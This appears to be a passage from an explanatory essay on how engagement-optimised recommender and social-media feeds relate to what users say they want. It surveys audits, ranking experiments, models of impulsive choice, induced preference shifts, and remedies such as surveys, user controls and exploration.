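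A signal that takes a little effort to send makes this easier. Suppose the platform adds a button for showing disinterest, and pressing it is a nuisance that subtracts 1 from the person's utility. Pressing it identifies the person's type, so they no longer have to give up the singer's song entirely. They only have to engage with such songs slightly less than half the time, because otherwise the system would still gain by playing them. The first song is then worth about 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 instead of 0, and the horizon falls from 5 songs to 3.5.

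The button helps least when the temptation is strongest. If the singer held the person's attention for ten times as long as calm music, the person could engage with fewer than one song in ten. Even if the penalty for pressing the button were just 0.5, the horizon would fall only to 4.85.

This model still requires the user to be highly rational. The deliberate self has to know what each kind of content is worth, understand how the system will interpret a skip, take other users' behavior into account and stick to a plan. Shirali acknowledges assuming that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm fully knows their strategies, and cites two studies with evidence that people do act strategically towards recommenders. But a person who opens an app to avoid thinking is unlikely to plan five items ahead, and probably needs the protection most.

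### What Twitter users said they wanted

Researchers can test revealed preference by asking people about the posts a platform chose for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the engagement-based ranking would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

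The table shows how the engagement-based tweets differed from the most recent ones. Differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much the recent tweets varied.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
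| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the most recent tweets, so the audit doesn't show that engagement ranking ignores what people say they want. But the algorithm chose political tweets that people wanted less, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site. The audit also compared tweets from accounts that each person already followed, so the anger can't be explained by people following angry accounts.

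The researchers then reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted. The new top ten contained less anger and partisanship. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated wants could therefore leave people hearing mostly from those who agree with them. Engagement ranking had picked about half of this small pool, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without the selection shifting towards each person's own side.

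A later study of young adults found less sign of narrowing. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), participants arranged news feeds to match what they wanted to see. Their feeds resembled the engagement-maximizing feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did, but contained a similar amount of news from across the political divide. Participants also said they wanted a range of political views.

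Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds with people's values rather than with their opinions of single posts. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X, recorded how each ranked 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used an AI model to label the values expressed in posts. The values in posts from accounts people followed correlated with their own (0.30 on average), but the values that X's feed algorithm amplified had a slight negative correlation with theirs (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

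Replies may help explain this. People mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to content that conflicted with theirs (−0.07), probably because people reply to argue. Since X gives replies so much weight, a user who argues with a post may receive more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test. Their data on participants' own behavior are also limited, with 961 labeled actions by 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement.

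### Changing the ranking

An audit can't show what would happen if a platform ranked posts differently, because people might spend less time there or adapt to the new feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) changed the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension assigned each person at random to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. One moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up, another did this and moved insults and outrage down, and a third added news from reliable sources. The other two replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties or to challenge stereotypes about them.

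Across the five alternatives, dislike of the other party relative to one's own fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. An algorithm trained on engagement doesn't necessarily maximize it. If the result for X is right, X's own ranking didn't maximize time spent on its desktop site.

People also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.04 standard deviations, mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. The researchers designed these rankings to serve a social goal, which can conflict with users' satisfaction just as engagement can. The effects were small, and only three of the ten planned outcomes changed significantly. The extension didn't change feeds on phones, so the experiment may understate what a platform could do.

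*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that more directly targeted what people wish they wanted. The 6,488 participants received recommendations tailored to either their actual or their ideal preferences. Those whose recommendations followed their ideal preferences clicked somewhat less, but felt better off and more often thought their time was well spent. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues predicts this result for people whose impulses conflict with their deliberate preferences.

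### When the feed changes the person

All these comparisons assume that a person's wants stay fixed when the feed changes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that a few weeks of exposure to a feed can change both people's opinions and the accounts they choose to follow. In the summer of 2023, they paid US users to spend about seven weeks on X's algorithmic or chronological feed, assigned at random, and 4,965 completed the study.

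Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. By the end, 11.7% of those who switched followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Partisanship didn't change significantly. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect. The researchers attribute this to people continuing to follow accounts the algorithm had introduced them to. The chronological and algorithmic users had chosen their feeds before the experiment, so they may also have differed in how easily their views changed.

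The result makes the Twitter audit harder to interpret. An algorithm may have suggested many of the accounts in a user's chronological feed, so the feed may not reflect only the user's own choices. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't capture this influence.

A platform that trains its system to maximize engagement over months also gives the system an incentive to change what people like. Suppose a user who sees a mix of cooking and politics clicks on five posts in ten. If the system shows only politics, the user clicks on four of the first ten posts, but becomes an enthusiast who clicks on nine in ten after that. Over 100 posts, the mix gets 50 clicks and politics alone gets 4 + 81 = 85. A system that maximizes only the next click would keep showing the mix, but one that plans ahead would accept the early loss and show only politics.

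Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose checking for this before a platform releases a new recommender. They train a model on past behavior to predict how users' preferences would change under the new system. They then compare the predicted preferences with ones they consider safe:

distance = Σ (value of the chosen items under the predicted preferences − their value under the safe preferences)

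If a user ends up valuing an item at 8 but would have valued it at 3 under the safe preferences, that item adds 5 to the distance. The safe preferences could be the user's initial preferences, or those they would have developed from seeing random items, which the paper calls natural shifts.

In simulations, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed all users towards the same preferences. One that maximized immediate engagement did so less strongly. Adding the distance as a penalty during training reduced the shifts while still producing engagement. But the simulated users followed a theory of how preferences change, and according to the paper, nobody has measured how often real recommenders cause harmful shifts. The method also needs a known rule linking preferences to choices. If people click impulsively and the rule leaves that out, the method could count a more tempting feed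 as a change in taste.

### Changes that people welcome

A large distance doesn't prove manipulation. Someone who discovers jazz through recommendations might end up far from where random songs would have led them, and be delighted. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that cause and effect alone can't separate welcome changes from manipulation. We also need to know people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recommender that changed this taste would be helpful. A recommender that made someone like gambling videos more would be harmful if they were trying to give them up.

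Their argument seems right about what manipulation means, but the distance measure can still be useful. Carroll and colleagues present a large distance as a reason to investigate, and accept that their method will penalize some harmless changes. A platform could use the measure to decide which shifts to ask people about.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a person's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. They concede that a recommender might get around this by first changing people's meta-preferences (their preferences about their own preferences). The recommender would also have to infer these from what people say or do, and both can be misleading.

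Kleinberg and colleagues avoid this problem by stipulating that the deliberate self's preferences are the user's real ones. That is reasonable for someone who regrets the hours they spend watching videos, but it may be wrong for someone who is glad of an unplanned evening. The data can't show which self should count, and the same limit applies to inferring goals from imperfect actions.

### Surveys and controls

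The simplest remedy is to ask users directly. Platforms already show some users questions such as "Is this worth your time?", then train a model to predict everyone else's answers. According to Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed at a workshop that ranking with such predictions can help retain users. But answers are far scarcer than clicks, so most rankings still rely mainly on engagement.

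Even a small survey can help a platform interpret its engagement data. In the video example with p = 0.7, users want five items per session and watch 7.3. If people report how much they wanted to watch, the platform can work out p from the difference. It can also check whether satisfaction rises with session length. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop watching. They warn against minimizing unwanted time alone, since people who never open the app don't waste any time on it.

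User controls let people correct a feed without waiting for a survey, but people often struggle to get the recommendations they want from them. How a platform asks people what they want seems to matter. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants described what they wanted in an interview, while others filled in a structured form. People preferred the interview-based feed to the baseline by 48% to 29%, and the rest had no preference. For the form-based feed, the difference was not significant (33% to 28%). People may have trouble turning what they want into settings, even if they can explain it in conversation.

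*Bonsai* (2025) describes a system that builds feeds from goals that users state in their own words. It also cites a 2020 Meta test in which feeds closer to chronological order reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Giving up engagement ranking can therefore cost a platform advertising revenue, even if users regretted some of the lost time.

### Waiting longer and exploring more

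A platform can also use delayed measures, such as whether people come back next month. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, this is better evidence than session length because the deliberate self decides whether to visit. A user whose time is worth 1.1 per item instead of 1 gets a net benefit of 2 from a session at p = 0, but would lose about 0.6 at p = 0.7. At p = 0.7 this user therefore stops visiting, while users with less to do elsewhere watch for longer. Longer sessions with fewer returning users are thus a warning sign.

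The measure has to cover enough time for users to adjust to a change in ranking, which takes about three months according to industry experience cited by Stray and colleagues. In a two-week test of p = 0.75, users who hadn't yet noticed the loss would watch eight items per session, and the change would look like a success. Even over a longer period, return visits are no better evidence of benefit than clicks if people open the app by habit. A system trained to maximize return visits over many months also has more time to increase them by changing people's preferences.

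None of these measures reveals whether a user would have liked something the platform never showed. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, study a platform that recommends two items at a time, choosing from a popular type that everyone likes moderately and a niche type that a few people love. If those people are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by never showing niche items.

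Click counts understate how much users lose from this. Suppose everyone values popular items at 1, while one user in ten values niche items at 9 and the others value them at −1. Under the paper's model of choice, a niche lover shown two popular items picks one of them 84% of the time, compared with almost 100% for two niche items. The average value of what they choose, counting the option of leaving, rises from 1.9 to 9.7. Engagement goes up by less than a fifth while the user's benefit grows fivefold, because a click counts the same whether the item is worth 1 or 9.

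The authors propose starting with one item of each type and dropping the niche one if the user's choices suggest that they don't care for it. They compare this with always recommending popular items:

| How much the platform values each step relative to the one before | Change in engagement | Change in users' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (only the next choice counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 90% | −1.2% | +51.1% |
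| 99% | −0.12% | +53.4% |

A patient platform loses almost nothing by exploring. But the users in this model choose by the Boltzmann formula and have no impulsive self, so the platform's only problem is that it doesn't know them well enough. Exploration can fix that, but it doesn't protect people from temptation, and a platform that explores widely could also discover what each person finds hardest to resist.

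### Stated wants can mislead too

Economists often trust what people do over what they say, because people give up nothing by answering a survey and their answers may not predict their behavior. They may give the answer they think the researcher wants, or answer differently when the question is reworded. Paid raters are often inconsistent as well, and there is no obvious reason to expect better from people answering a survey between two videos.

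A profile of stated interests also leaves out a lot. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests listed by 698 users of news recommenders with the news they clicked on. For 77% of them, the category they clicked on most was among their stated interests. But the overlap between the whole list and the categories they read most averaged only 0.23, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Someone who lists three interests and mainly reads three categories, with one in common, would score 0.2. The profiles may still be accurate, since a person with no general interest in the weather will still read about a storm heading for their town.

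People may also sincerely name a priority but not reward the features a designer would use to represent it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset in which people state what they value in chatbot answers and then rate some. Their stated priorities matched the qualities they saw in the answers they rated, but on average had almost no relationship with the text features designed to measure those qualities. Requests about length, however, did reflect how much weight people gave to length. A platform that relies on surveys would therefore do better to ask about specific features than about general priorities.

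Some behavior is also more deliberate than the rest. On X, both Democrats and Republicans tended to like and repost content that fitted their stated values, and to follow accounts that did the same. A platform could give more weight to these actions and less to replies without surveying users, though people might use the like button differently once it had more influence on what they saw.
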